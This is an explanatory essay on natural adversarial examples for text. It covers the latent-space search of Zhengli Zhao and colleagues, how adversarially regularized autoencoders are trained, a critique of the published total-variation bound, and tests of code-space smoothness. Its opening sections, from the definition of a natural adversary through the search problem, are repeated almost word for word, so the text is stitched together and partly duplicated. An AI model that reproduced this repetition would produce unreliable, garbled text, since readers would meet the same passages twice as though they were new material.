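# Adversarially regularized autoencoders and inverter search for natural text adversaries

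## What is a natural text adversary, and why look for one in a latent space?

A natural text adversary is a fluent sentence that is close to an original sentence but that a text classifier labels differently. A generative model, a program trained to produce new text resembling its training data, generates the sentence and also determines which sentences count as close. Researchers look for such sentences to find out how easily a classifier's answer shifts under changes that a person might plausibly have made. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhengli Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) introduced the method.

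One of their examples pairs the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" with the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog." The classifier, an LSTM (a kind of neural network that processes a sentence word by word), has to label the relation between the two sentences, and it correctly returns "contradiction". When the hypothesis changes to "The person is walking a dog" and the premise stays the same, the classifier returns "entailment". The man in the premise is still grilling, not walking a dog, so the new label looks like a plain mistake, though not every published example is as clear.

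The task is textual entailment, which has three labels. A premise entails a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis true, contradicts it if it rules the hypothesis out, and is neutral to it otherwise. In the paper's example, "Children smiling and waving at camera" entails "There are children present" and contradicts "The kids are frowning". A hypothesis that the children are siblings would be neutral, because the premise neither establishes it nor rules it out. The sentences come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 English sentence pairs that people wrote and labelled.

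### Small changes to pictures and to sentences

The idea of an adversarial example took shape mostly in image classification. An image is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can alter all of them very slightly so that the picture looks the same to a person while the classifier gets it wrong. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first such images against deep networks, in 2014, although spammers had been adding characters to emails to get past filters well before that. In essence the survey treats the attack as a minimisation problem. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, find

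$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

with every pixel value staying in its permitted range.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual explanation of why a tiny change to an image can fool a classifier. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in the pixels, $s(x) \approx w^\top x + b$, then changing every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score increases it by about $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each term is tiny, but an image has thousands of pixels, so the sum can easily push the score over the decision boundary. The fast gradient sign method, due to Goodfellow and colleagues, does this to a real network, using the gradient of the network's loss in place of $w$. In its best-known demonstration, the network classifies an altered picture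 of a panda as a gibbon, though the picture looks no different.

That method needs the gradient, which requires access to the model's internals. Yuan and colleagues call this white-box access. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and see the label or confidence score that comes back. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues assume black-box access and use only the predicted label. This let them attack random forests, which have no gradients, and Google Translate through its public interface. For Google Translate, they used a yes-or-no test on the translation in place of the label.

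The recipe also needs inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Images can, but a sentence is a string of items from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible edit changes a whole character or word. Any reader can see such an edit, and it may break the grammar or reverse the meaning, as inserting "not" can. A neural classifier does turn words into vectors internally, but slightly changing one of those vectors generally produces a vector that matches no word. Earlier attacks on text therefore erased or replaced words using hand-made rules, or relied on people. Jia and Liang, for example, fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding distracting sentences to a paragraph, but needed human workers to repair those sentences.

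### A space in which small steps make sense

The way around this is to perturb a vector from which a trained model can generate the sentence, rather than the sentence itself. Spaces of such learned vectors are called latent spaces. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues illustrate the benefit they hope for with a toy example. Their training points lie along a curve in the plane, and a classifier splits the plane with a horizontal line. From a point below the line, the shortest way across is straight up, into a region where no data occur. A latent search moves along the curve instead and crosses the line at a point that could have occurred in the data. For text, the curve corresponds to grammatical sentences and the rest of the plane to word salad.

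*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, likewise calls an example natural if it lies on the manifold of natural inputs, which is the curve in the toy picture. Besides grammar, another reason to look for natural adversaries is that a deployed classifier is unlikely ever to meet worst-case pixel noise, so its failures on such noise are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary variation.

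Building a latent space for sentences takes two standard devices. The first is an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder $E$ turns a sentence $x$ into a code $c$, a vector of 300 numbers in the text experiments, and the decoder $D$ turns a code back into a sentence. Training raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the original sentence given its code. On its own this makes a poor place to search, because the training puts no constraint on what lies between the codes of real sentences. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, remark that autoencoders often end up with a code space free of any structure. (The Zhao here is Jake Zhao, a different person from Zhengli Zhao.)

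The second device is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, also a pair of networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, the critic learns to tell artificial data from real data, and the generator learns to defeat the critic. In the sentence model the "data" are codes. The generator $G$ takes a noise vector $z$, 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and returns a code. The critic $C$ compares these codes with the ones the encoder makes from real sentences. The objective, in a form that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017, is

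$$\min_G \max_C \; \mathbb{E}_x[C(E(x))] - \mathbb{E}_z[C(G(z))].$$

If the critic's output can't change faster than its input, the inner maximum equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the real codes and the generated ones. If the two sets of codes were heaps of sand, this distance would be the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it is carried. The Wasserstein-1 distance shrinks gradually as the generated codes approach the real ones, so the generator gets a useful training signal even while its codes are still far off.

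An adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE) is an autoencoder and a GAN of this kind trained jointly, so that codes from noise and codes from sentences come to resemble each other. If training succeeds, a random noise vector should decode to something like a sentence, and nearby noise vectors should mostly decode to similar sentences.

However, the generator only maps noise to codes. Searching near a given sentence requires knowing which noise vector corresponds to it, so Zhengli Zhao and colleagues add an inverter network, $I$. The inverter maps the sentence's code to a noise vector from which the generator should reproduce that code.

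### The search problem

With these parts in place the definition is short. Let $z' = I(E(x))$ be the noise vector that the inverter assigns to the original sentence. The natural adversary of $x$ is the sentence $x^*$ given by

$$x^* = D(G(z^*)), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - z'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(D(G(\tilde z))) \neq f(x).$$

Among all noise vectors whose decoded sentence changes the prediction of $f$, $z^*$ is the one nearest to $z'$, the noise vector of the original sentence. (The paper's formula is the general version, in which one generator maps noise directly to data. For text, a decoder turns the generator's output into a sentence.) In the entailment task, $f$ also takes the premise, which stays fixed. The length $\Delta z = \|z^* - z'\|$ is the adversary distance.

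This is the same problem as for images, except that distance is measured in the noise space instead of in pixels. Nobody can solve it exactly, since $f$ is a black box and the decoder's output changes abruptly from one sentence to another. In practice, one samples noise vectors and keeps the nearest one whose decoded sentence changes $f$'s prediction. The distance to that vector is an upper bound on the smallest distance.

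The constraint compares two predictions, and the true label appears nowhere in it. I think this matters more than anything else in the definition.

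## What is a natural text adversary, and why look for one in a latent space?

A natural text adversary is a fluent sentence that a text classifier labels differently from a nearby original sentence. A generative model, a program that has learned to produce new text resembling its training data, writes the sentence and also defines what counts as nearby. Researchers look for such sentences to find out how easily a classifier's answer shifts under changes that a person might plausibly have made. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhengli Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) introduced the method.

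In one published example, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog." The classifier, an LSTM (a kind of neural network that processes a sentence word by word), has to label the relation between the two sentences, and it correctly returns "contradiction". When the hypothesis is changed to "The person is walking a dog" and the premise stays the same, the classifier returns "entailment". The man is still grilling, not walking a dog, so the new label looks like a plain mistake, though not every published example is as clear.

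The task is textual entailment, which has three labels. A premise entails a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis true, contradicts the hypothesis if it rules it out, and is neutral otherwise. In the paper's example, "Children smiling and waving at camera" entails "There are children present" and contradicts "The kids are frowning". A hypothesis that the children are siblings would be neutral, because the premise doesn't settle whether they are. The sentences come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 English sentence pairs that people wrote and labelled.

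### Small changes to pictures and to sentences

The idea of an adversarial example took shape mostly in image classification. An image is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can alter all of them very slightly so that the picture looks the same to a person while the classifier gets it wrong. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first such images against deep networks, in 2014, although spammers had been adding characters to emails to get past filters well before that. In essence the survey treats the attack as a minimisation problem. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, find

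$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

with every pixel value staying in its permitted range.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) review the usual explanation of why a tiny change can be enough in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Suppose the classifier's score is roughly linear in the pixels, $s(x) \approx w^\top x + b$. Moving every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score increases it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each term is tiny, but an image can have thousands of pixels, so the sum can push the score over the decision boundary. The fast gradient sign method, due to Goodfellow and colleagues, does this to a real network, using the gradient of the network's loss in place of $w$. In its best-known demonstration, the network labels a picture of a panda a "gibbon" even though the picture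 looks no different.

That recipe needs the gradient, which requires access to the model's internals. Yuan and colleagues call this white-box access. A black-box attacker can only submit an input and get back a label or a confidence score, and each submission is called a query. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues assume black-box access and use only the predicted label. This let them attack random forests, which have no gradients, and Google Translate through its public interface, where they used a yes-or-no test on the translation in place of the label.

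The recipe also needs inputs that can be changed very slightly. This is much harder with text than with images, because a sentence is a string of items from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest possible edit changes a whole character or word, which any reader can see, and it may break the grammar or reverse the meaning, as inserting "not" can. A neural classifier turns words into vectors internally, but a slightly changed vector generally corresponds to no word. Some earlier attacks on text therefore erased or replaced words by hand-made rules. Others relied on people. For example, Jia and Liang fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding distracting sentences to a paragraph, but needed human workers to repair those sentences.

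### A space in which small steps make sense

One can avoid this problem by perturbing a vector from which a trained model can generate the sentence, rather than the sentence itself. The space of such learned vectors is called a latent space. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues illustrate the benefit they hope for with a toy example, in which the training points lie along a curve in the plane and a classifier splits the plane with a horizontal line. From a point below the line, the shortest way across is straight up, into a region where no data occur. A latent search instead follows the curve and crosses the line at a point that could have occurred in the data. For text, the curve represents grammatical sentences, and the rest of the plane represents ungrammatical strings of words.

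The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* uses "natural" in this sense: an example is natural if it lies on the manifold of natural inputs, which is the curve in the toy picture. Besides grammar, a second reason to look for natural adversaries is that a deployed classifier is unlikely to meet worst-case pixel noise, so its failures on such noise are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary variation.

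Building a latent space for sentences takes two standard devices. The first is an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder $E$ turns a sentence $x$ into a code $c$, a vector of 300 numbers in the text experiments, and the decoder $D$ turns a code back into a sentence. Training raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the original sentence given its code. On its own this makes a poor place to search, because the training puts no constraint on what lies between the codes of real sentences. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, remark that autoencoders often end up with a code space free of any structure. (The Zhao here is Jake Zhao, a different person from Zhengli Zhao.)

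The second device is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, also a pair of networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, the critic learns to tell artificial data from real data, and the generator learns to defeat the critic. In the sentence model the "data" are codes. The generator $G$ takes a noise vector $z$, 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and returns a code. The critic $C$ compares these codes with the ones the encoder makes from real sentences. The objective, in a form that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017, is

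$$\min_G \max_C \; \mathbb{E}_x[C(E(x))] - \mathbb{E}_z[C(G(z))].$$

If the critic's output can't change faster than its input, the inner maximum equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the real codes and the generated ones. If each set of codes were a heap of sand, this distance would be the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it is carried. The distance shrinks gradually as the generated codes approach the real ones, so the generator gets a useful training signal even while its codes are still far off.

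An adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE) trains the two devices jointly, so that codes from noise and codes from sentences come to resemble each other. If training succeeds, a random noise vector should decode to something like a sentence, and nearby noise vectors should mostly decode to similar sentences.

However, the generator only maps noise to codes, so searching near a given sentence requires finding the noise vector that corresponds to it. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues therefore add another network, the inverter $I$, which maps a sentence's code to a noise vector from which the generator should reproduce that code.

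### The search problem

With these parts in place the definition is short. Let $z' = I(E(x))$ be the noise vector that the inverter assigns to the original sentence. The natural adversary of $x$ is the sentence $x^*$ given by

$$x^* = D(G(z^*)), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - z'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(D(G(\tilde z))) \neq f(x).$$

Among all noise vectors whose decoded sentence changes the prediction of $f$, $z^*$ is the one closest to $z'$, the noise vector of the original sentence. The distance between them, $\Delta z = \|z^* - z'\|$, is called the adversary distance. The paper gives the general version, in which a generator maps noise directly to data. For text, a decoder turns the generator's output into a sentence. In the entailment task, $f$ also takes the premise, which stays fixed.

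This is the same problem as for images, except that closeness is measured in the noise space instead of in pixels. Solving it exactly is impractical because $f$ is a black box and the decoder's output changes abruptly from one sentence to another. Instead, one can sample noise vectors and keep the nearest one whose decoded sentence is an adversary. Its distance is an upper bound on the smallest distance.

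The constraint compares two predictions and doesn't use the true label. Suppose the search rewrites the hypothesis about the dog as "The man is cooking". The correct label is now entailment, so a classifier that returns "entailment" is right, but the definition still counts the sentence as an adversary. The definition also doesn't require the classifier to have been right about the original. And it misses failures in which a rewrite changes the correct label but the classifier's answer stays the same. The reading-comprehension models that Jia and Liang attacked failed by being too stable in this way, overlooking small differences that mattered.

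Song and colleagues do put the true label into their definitions. They posit an oracle $o$ that stands for human judgement. An image $x$ is then a perturbation-based adversarial example if some test image $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of it and

$$f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x).$$

The middle equality is label preservation, which means a person would give the changed input the same label as the original. Researchers can take this for granted when the change is faint pixel noise, but not when it is a step through a latent space. Song and colleagues searched the latent space of a GAN that takes the intended digit as an extra input, collected 1,000 misclassified images per digit, and had five crowd workers vote on each image. Against one of the two defended classifiers they tested, the workers accepted 86.6% of the images as the intended digit overall, but only 48.3% of those intended as the digit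 1. A search for disagreement between a classifier and an intended label will therefore turn up badly drawn digits as well as classifier mistakes, and the sentence generator doesn't even have an intended label to work from.

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the gap, describing it as an implicit assumption that small enough perturbations stay within the class. They point out that the fast gradient sign method also leaves the class when $\epsilon$ is large. The comparison is only partly convincing, because anyone can see from a picture that $\epsilon$ was small, but a distance in noise space isn't visible in the same way, and one has to read the decoded sentence to know how its meaning changed.

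### Another meaning of "natural"

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses the phrase "natural adversarial example" in an unrelated sense, to mean an unmodified real photograph that classifiers get wrong. This is Kevin Zhao, the third Zhao cited here. The team downloaded labelled pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, removed those that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly, and picked clear images from the remainder by hand. This reduced 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 80. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. A different network, DenseNet-121, classifies about 2% of them correctly, compared with an estimated 90% for people.

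*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) distinguishes these images by their "perturbation", which occurs in natural settings rather than being crafted by an adversary. People have checked the label of such a photograph, but there is no original from which to measure its distance. A decoded sentence does have an original, so its distance can be measured, but its label is unknown until somebody reads it.

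### Two papers and their notation

Jake Zhao, Yoon Kim, Kelly Zhang, Alexander Rush and Yann LeCun released the ARAE paper in June 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They wanted a model that could generate and edit text, for example by turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one. Zhao, Dua and Singh released *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* in October 2017 and presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. They used the ARAE design with a different encoder, and their acknowledgements thank Jake Zhao for sharing his code.

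Readers who go back and forth between the two papers should watch the letters. Both use $z$, for different things, and both use $f$.

| Object | Jake Zhao and colleagues | Zhengli Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code (300 numbers) | $z$ | $c$ |
| Noise vector (100 numbers) | $s$ | $z$ |
| Critic | $f_w$ | $\mathcal{C}_\omega$ |
| Target classifier | none | $f$ |

From here on $c$ is always a code, $z$ a noise vector and $f$ the classifier under attack. In those letters, a single trial of the search is the chain

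$$x \xrightarrow{\;E\;} c \xrightarrow{\;I\;} z' \xrightarrow{\text{perturb}} \tilde z \xrightarrow{\;G\;} \tilde c \xrightarrow{\;D\;} \tilde x \xrightarrow{\text{query}} f(\tilde x).$$

The encoder turns "The man is walking his dog" into a code, and the inverter turns the code into a noise vector. The search adds a small random vector to this noise vector. The generator turns the sum into a new code, and the decoder turns that code into a new sentence, perhaps "The person is walking a dog". The classifier receives the new sentence and the premise about the grill as one query.

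## How does an adversarially regularized autoencoder learn a space of sentence codes?

The encoder, generator and decoder in that chain come from the ARAE. Their training ends before any search begins and uses only unlabelled sentences, not the target classifier. In the version that Jake Zhao and colleagues built for SNLI sentences, the encoder and decoder are LSTMs, each with one layer of 300 units. (The adversary search uses a different encoder.) The code is the encoder's last internal state, rescaled to length 1, so every sentence becomes a point on a sphere in 300 dimensions. The generator and the critic are small feed-forward networks.

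The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda \, W(P_E, P_G).$$

The first term measures how badly the decoder reproduces sentences from their codes. The second is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distribution $P_E$ of the encoder's codes and the distribution $P_G$ of the generator's codes. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

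### Three alternating steps

$W$ has no formula to differentiate, so the critic has to estimate it, and the estimate goes out of date as soon as the codes change. Training therefore cycles through three steps, each on a batch of $m$ sentences $x_i$ and, where needed, $m$ noise vectors $z_i$.

The cycle starts with reconstruction, which adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_D(x_i \mid E(x_i)).$$

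At each position in a sentence, the decoder takes the code and the preceding words and returns a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities given to its words. For "The man is walking his dog", the loss is low if the decoder, given the code, assigns a high probability to "The" at the start, to "man" after "The", and so on. Jake Zhao's team also added Gaussian noise to the codes and reduced it gradually to zero, so early in training the decoder had to reproduce sentences from slightly altered codes.

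Next comes the critic, which gives every code a score. This step adjusts the critic's weights to increase

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C(E(x_i)) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C(G(z_i)),$$

the gap between the average score of real codes and the average score of generated ones. Without the restriction that its output can't change faster than its input, the critic could widen the gap for ever by multiplying all its scores by a larger number.

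*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) enforces the restriction by clipping every weight of the critic to a small interval after each update, and the ARAE does the same with the interval from −0.01 to 0.01. Clipping limits the critic's steepness to some unknown number $K$ instead of 1. So $\hat W$ estimates $K$ times the distance at best, and less if the clipped network can't represent the best critic. Arjovsky and colleagues call clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" (a Lipschitz constraint is a cap on steepness). A wide interval slows the critic's training, and a narrow one can make the gradients vanish. They kept clipping because it was simple and worked well enough. The unknown scale matters little for the ARAE, because training requires only the direction in which to move the codes.

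The last step of the cycle, the adversarial step, holds the critic fixed and adjusts the encoder and generator to reduce $\hat W$. The encoder moves real codes towards regions where the critic's scores are lower, and the generator moves its own codes towards regions where they are higher, so the two sets approach each other. In an ordinary GAN, the real data are fixed and only the generated samples move. The text model updates the critic five times for each adversarial step, because the critic's gradient becomes more reliable as the critic approaches its optimum.

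The encoder could reduce the distance to zero by giving every sentence the same code, which the generator would soon learn to copy. Reconstruction prevents this, because the decoder can't tell sentences apart if their codes are identical. Jake Zhao and colleagues measured the trade-off between the two terms on restaurant and business reviews. They trained one decoder for positive sentences and another for negative ones, and trained the encoder to remove the sentiment from the code. Decoding a positive review with the negative decoder should then reverse its sentiment. For example, "great indoor mall" became "no smoking mall". With $\lambda = 1$, an automatic classifier judged 73.4% of the reversals successful, and the output scored 31.15 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording. With $\lambda = 10$, success rose to 81.8% and BLEU fell to 20.18. An autoencoder without the adversarial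 terms stayed closest to the original wording, with a BLEU of 37.28, but reversed the sentiment in only 59.3% of cases.

### Why no gradient has to pass through words

A GAN that generates text directly is hard to train because the generator has to choose individual words. A small change in the generator's weights usually leaves the chosen word the same, and occasionally replaces it with a completely different one. The derivative of the critic's score with respect to those weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. Other researchers had tried two solutions. Policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning, reward the generator for word choices that score well. The Gumbel-Softmax method replaces the choice of one word with a smooth blend of several. Jake Zhao and colleagues judged that neither had yet produced robust representations of sentences.

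The ARAE needs neither, because its critic compares codes, which are continuous. The critic's score changes smoothly with the code, and the code changes smoothly with the weights of the encoder or the generator. Words enter the training only as the encoder's input and as the sentence that the decoder should reproduce, and both come directly from the corpus. The decoder has to choose words only after training, when someone wants to read the sentence that a code represents.

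### Why a learned prior

The prior is the distribution from which codes are drawn to generate new sentences. The ARAE extends the adversarial autoencoder of Makhzani and colleagues (2015), a simpler design that has no generator and uses a fixed Gaussian as the prior. In that design, the critic compares the encoder's codes with vectors drawn from the Gaussian, and the encoder alone has to make the two distributions match.

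When Jake Zhao and colleagues trained a text model with a fixed prior, it produced the same few sentences over and over, a failure known as mode collapse. They measured this with reverse perplexity. They drew 100,000 sentences from the model, trained a separate language model on them, and tested that language model on real sentences outside its training data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, so lower is better. It was 27.4 when the language model was trained on real sentences and 82.2 when it was trained on ARAE samples. With samples from the fixed-prior model it was 980, because a language model trained on only a few different sentences predicts others badly.

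Because the prior is learned, the encoder no longer has to fit its codes to a distribution chosen in advance. Jake Zhao's team acknowledge that this leaves the codes much less constrained, but they found that a simple generator still regularizes the encoder considerably. A small feed-forward network can transform a Gaussian into only a limited range of distributions, and the encoder has to keep its codes close to what that network can produce, so the codes and prior can't settle on an arbitrarily complicated distribution.

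Later experiments suggest that the collapse came more from the particular set-up than from fixed priors in general. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, trained adversarial autoencoders with a fixed Gaussian prior and report very stable training, although the basic version generated poor sentences. Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, also got usable results with a fixed prior spread evenly over a sphere. They found that a plain autoencoder with codes on the unit sphere and noise added during training did about as well as its adversarial counterpart. On their corpus of 200,000 news summaries, one such autoencoder generated sentences at least as well as every other type of model they tried, including the ARAE. The ARAE also keeps its codes on the unit sphere and adds noise, so some of the performance credited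 to its critic may come from these two simpler techniques.

### The bound on total variation distance

Matching codes is only a means to an end. What one wants is for the generated sentences to be distributed like the real ones, and it isn't obvious that the training achieves this. Jake Zhao and colleagues connect the two with a bound on the total variation distance. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a sentence $x$ in the real data and $q(x)$ is its probability under the model, this distance is

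$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no sentence in common.

The proof rests on a theorem by Tolstikhin and colleagues, from *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2017), but the part that matters here has a short argument. Suppose the encoder's codes and the generator's codes have exactly the same distribution. Draw a real sentence $x$, encode it, and decode the code to get a reconstruction $\hat x$. Since its code might just as well have come from the generator, $\hat x$ is distributed like a generated sentence. Each pair $(x, \hat x)$ therefore moves a bit of probability from the real distribution to the model's, and moves it somewhere else only when $\hat x \neq x$. Turning $p$ into $q$ requires moving at least $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ of the probability, so

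$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \Pr(\hat x \neq x).$$

Reconstruction errors are in turn limited by the reconstruction loss. If the decoder returns the most probable sentence and that isn't $x$, then $x$ has a probability of at most one half, because two sentences can't both have more than half. Its loss $-\log p_D(x \mid E(x))$ is then at least $\log 2$. If the decoder does return $x$, the loss is at least 0. Averaging over sentences gives

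$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \frac{1}{\log 2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p_D(x \mid E(x))\big].$$

The published bound has $2/\log 2$ in front instead of $1/\log 2$. The extra 2 comes from the last line of the proof, which equates the total variation distance with twice the transport cost, the smallest share of probability that has to move. That would be correct if the distance were defined without the factor ½, but the paper's main text includes it. Suppose a language has two sentences, with real probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and model probabilities 0.5 and 0.5. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving 0.2 of the probability, and the paper's definition also gives ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The two quantities are equal, so the 2 is unnecessary. The published inequality is still true, but twice as loose as it needs to be.

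Finding the most probable of all possible sentences is infeasible, so the team decoded greedily, taking the most probable word at each position. They treat this as an approximation, but the bound still holds. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, and none of these exceeds 1. If $x$ has a probability above one half, each of its words must therefore also have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding picks every word of $x$ correctly.

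Exact agreement between the two code distributions is a much more demanding assumption. Training only penalises the difference between them, as measured by a clipped critic. The team plotted the codes' average length and total variance, and both matched across the two distributions after several epochs (passes through the training data). However, distributions can match on these two measures and still differ in many other ways. The team acknowledges that the practical method approximates the theory in many ways and leaves open how large the gap is.

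A more basic problem is that the bound is too weak to be informative at the losses the model reached. On intact sentences, the ARAE's average reconstruction loss was 2.19. Dividing this by $\log 2$ gives an upper bound of about 3.2 on the total variation distance, and the published constant gives about 6.3, but that distance can never exceed 1. Even the tighter bound rules nothing out unless the loss is below 0.69. The theory gives a reason to combine the two terms of the objective, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained model.

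### Sample quality

The direct evidence on generated sentences comes from perplexity. Besides reverse perplexity, Jake Zhao and colleagues computed forward perplexity by training a language model on real sentences and testing it on generated ones. Forward perplexity measures fluency but misses mode collapse, because a model that repeats one good sentence scores well. All the models were the same size. A plain autoencoder has no prior to sample from, so the team fitted a Gaussian to its codes after training and sampled from that.

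| Source of sentences | Reverse perplexity | Forward perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 27.4 | – |
| ARAE | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| Language model | 90.6 | 18.8 |
| Plain autoencoder | 97.3 | 87.8 |
| Autoencoder with fixed prior | 980 | not given |

The ARAE beat the plain autoencoder on both measures. Its samples were also slightly better training material than the language model's, which suggests that they covered more of the variety in the corpus, but they were much less fluent. I wouldn't make much of the difference in reverse perplexity between 82.2 and 90.6, because the paper gives one number per model with no indication of spread. The team also found reverse perplexity useful for deciding when to stop training, which may have favoured the ARAE on that measure.

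The printed samples are consistent with the forward perplexity. Some are fine, such as "A woman is seeing a man in the river" and "The dogs are sleeping in bed". Others are not, such as "The Two boys in glasses are all girl" and "The man got stolen with young dinner bag". Most sound like SNLI captions, but many don't make sense when read closely. This matters because a search for natural adversaries needs fluent sentences, and many in the space it searches aren't fluent. However, these samples come from random noise vectors, while a search starts near the noise vector of a real sentence, where the output may be better.

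### Do similar sentences get nearby codes?

Besides good samples, the search needs small steps in the noise space to produce small changes in the sentence. The bound doesn't cover this. Jake Zhao and colleagues tested for this smoothness in several ways.

In one test, the team swapped words in a sentence, encoded the scrambled version, and measured the loss when reconstructing the original sentence from the scrambled version's code.

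| Number of swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 1.06 | 4.51 | 6.61 | 9.14 | 9.97 |
| ARAE | 2.19 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 6.86 | 7.47 |

With no swaps, the plain autoencoder was clearly better, but from one swap onwards the ARAE assigned the original sentence a higher probability. Given "A woman sunglasses wearing", the ARAE returned "A woman wearing sunglasses", while the plain autoencoder returned "A woman sunglasses wearing sunglasses". The ARAE doesn't always recover the original. From "Pets down the galloping street", a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street", it produced "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine", which changes the verb and adds a ravine. Such drift helps an adversary search by keeping the output readable, but hurts it by altering what the sentence means.

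In a second test, the team compared the codes directly. For each of 250 sentences, they picked 100 others within five word edits and computed the average cosine similarity of their codes, which is 1 when two codes point in the same direction. The similarity was high for the ARAE, and well above the plain autoencoder's.

Shen and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For each test sentence from a set of short Yelp reviews, they found the 10 nearest neighbours by edit distance and checked how many were also among its nearest neighbours in the code space. For the ARAE the share was below 1%, so low that they left it off their graph. Both findings can be true, because if an encoder puts all its codes into a narrow region, any two sentences will have similar codes, including two that share most of their words, yet a sentence's closest neighbours in that region may be unrelated to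 it. The cosine test would have needed a comparison with random pairs of sentences to rule this out. The corpora also differed, and because the ARAE is hard to train reliably, it may have trained badly when another group used it. Still, the neighbour test seems to me more relevant here, because a search that moves outward from a sentence reaches its nearest neighbours first.

Shen and colleagues also have a theoretical explanation. They prove that if an autoencoder's codes match a fixed prior perfectly and its encoder is powerful enough to assign any training sentence to any code, the best achievable reconstruction loss is the same for every one-to-one assignment, including a random one. The networks treat each sentence as a separate symbol, and the loss doesn't reward placing "The man is walking" near "The man is running". The researchers demonstrated this with 500 strings of zeros and ones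 in five clear clusters. An adversarial autoencoder reconstructed every string perfectly and matched its prior, but jumbled the clusters in its code space. The theorem covers fixed priors and perfectly trained models, so it doesn't strictly apply to the ARAE. But a learned prior doesn't reward similarity either, so any smoothness in the ARAE must come from the noise, the networks' limited capacity and the course of training.

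To fix this, they deleted random words from each sentence before encoding it and trained the decoder to restore the original. Two sentences that differ by a word or two can become identical after these deletions, so training favours keeping their codes close together. The autoencoder preserved neighbours 1.5 to 2 times as well with this change as without it.

The remaining test in the ARAE paper most resembles an adversary search, because it involves changing a noise vector and checking the resulting sentence. Jake Zhao and colleagues generated a million sentences and parsed them to find the subject, main verb and modifier of each. To change "sleeping" to "walking", they subtracted the average noise vector of sentences with the verb "sleeping" and added the average for "walking". They report that this produced the intended change in 70% to 92% of cases, depending on the word. In one successful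 case, "The people shine or looks into an area" became "The dog arrives or looks into an area".

The success criterion was generous. For each shifted vector, the team sampled 100 sentences from the decoder and counted a success if at least one contained the wanted change. If every sampled sentence had a 2.5% chance of containing it, 92% of the cases would still pass. In the sentences that passed, on average between 67% and 80% of the words also occurred in the original, so the rest of the sentence often changed too. Shen and colleagues tried to change the tense of Yelp sentences by adding an offset to the code, and scored the resulting sentence itself. The ARAE succeeded 17.2% of the time, and one of its attempts produced "amazing egg of the may i actually!" Their own model succeeded 50.3% of the time.

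Jake Zhao's team also decoded points along a straight line between two random points in the latent space. The sentences changed in jumps. For example, three points in a row gave "A lot of people is outdoors in an urban setting". A search in this space will therefore often take a step that decodes to the same sentence as before.

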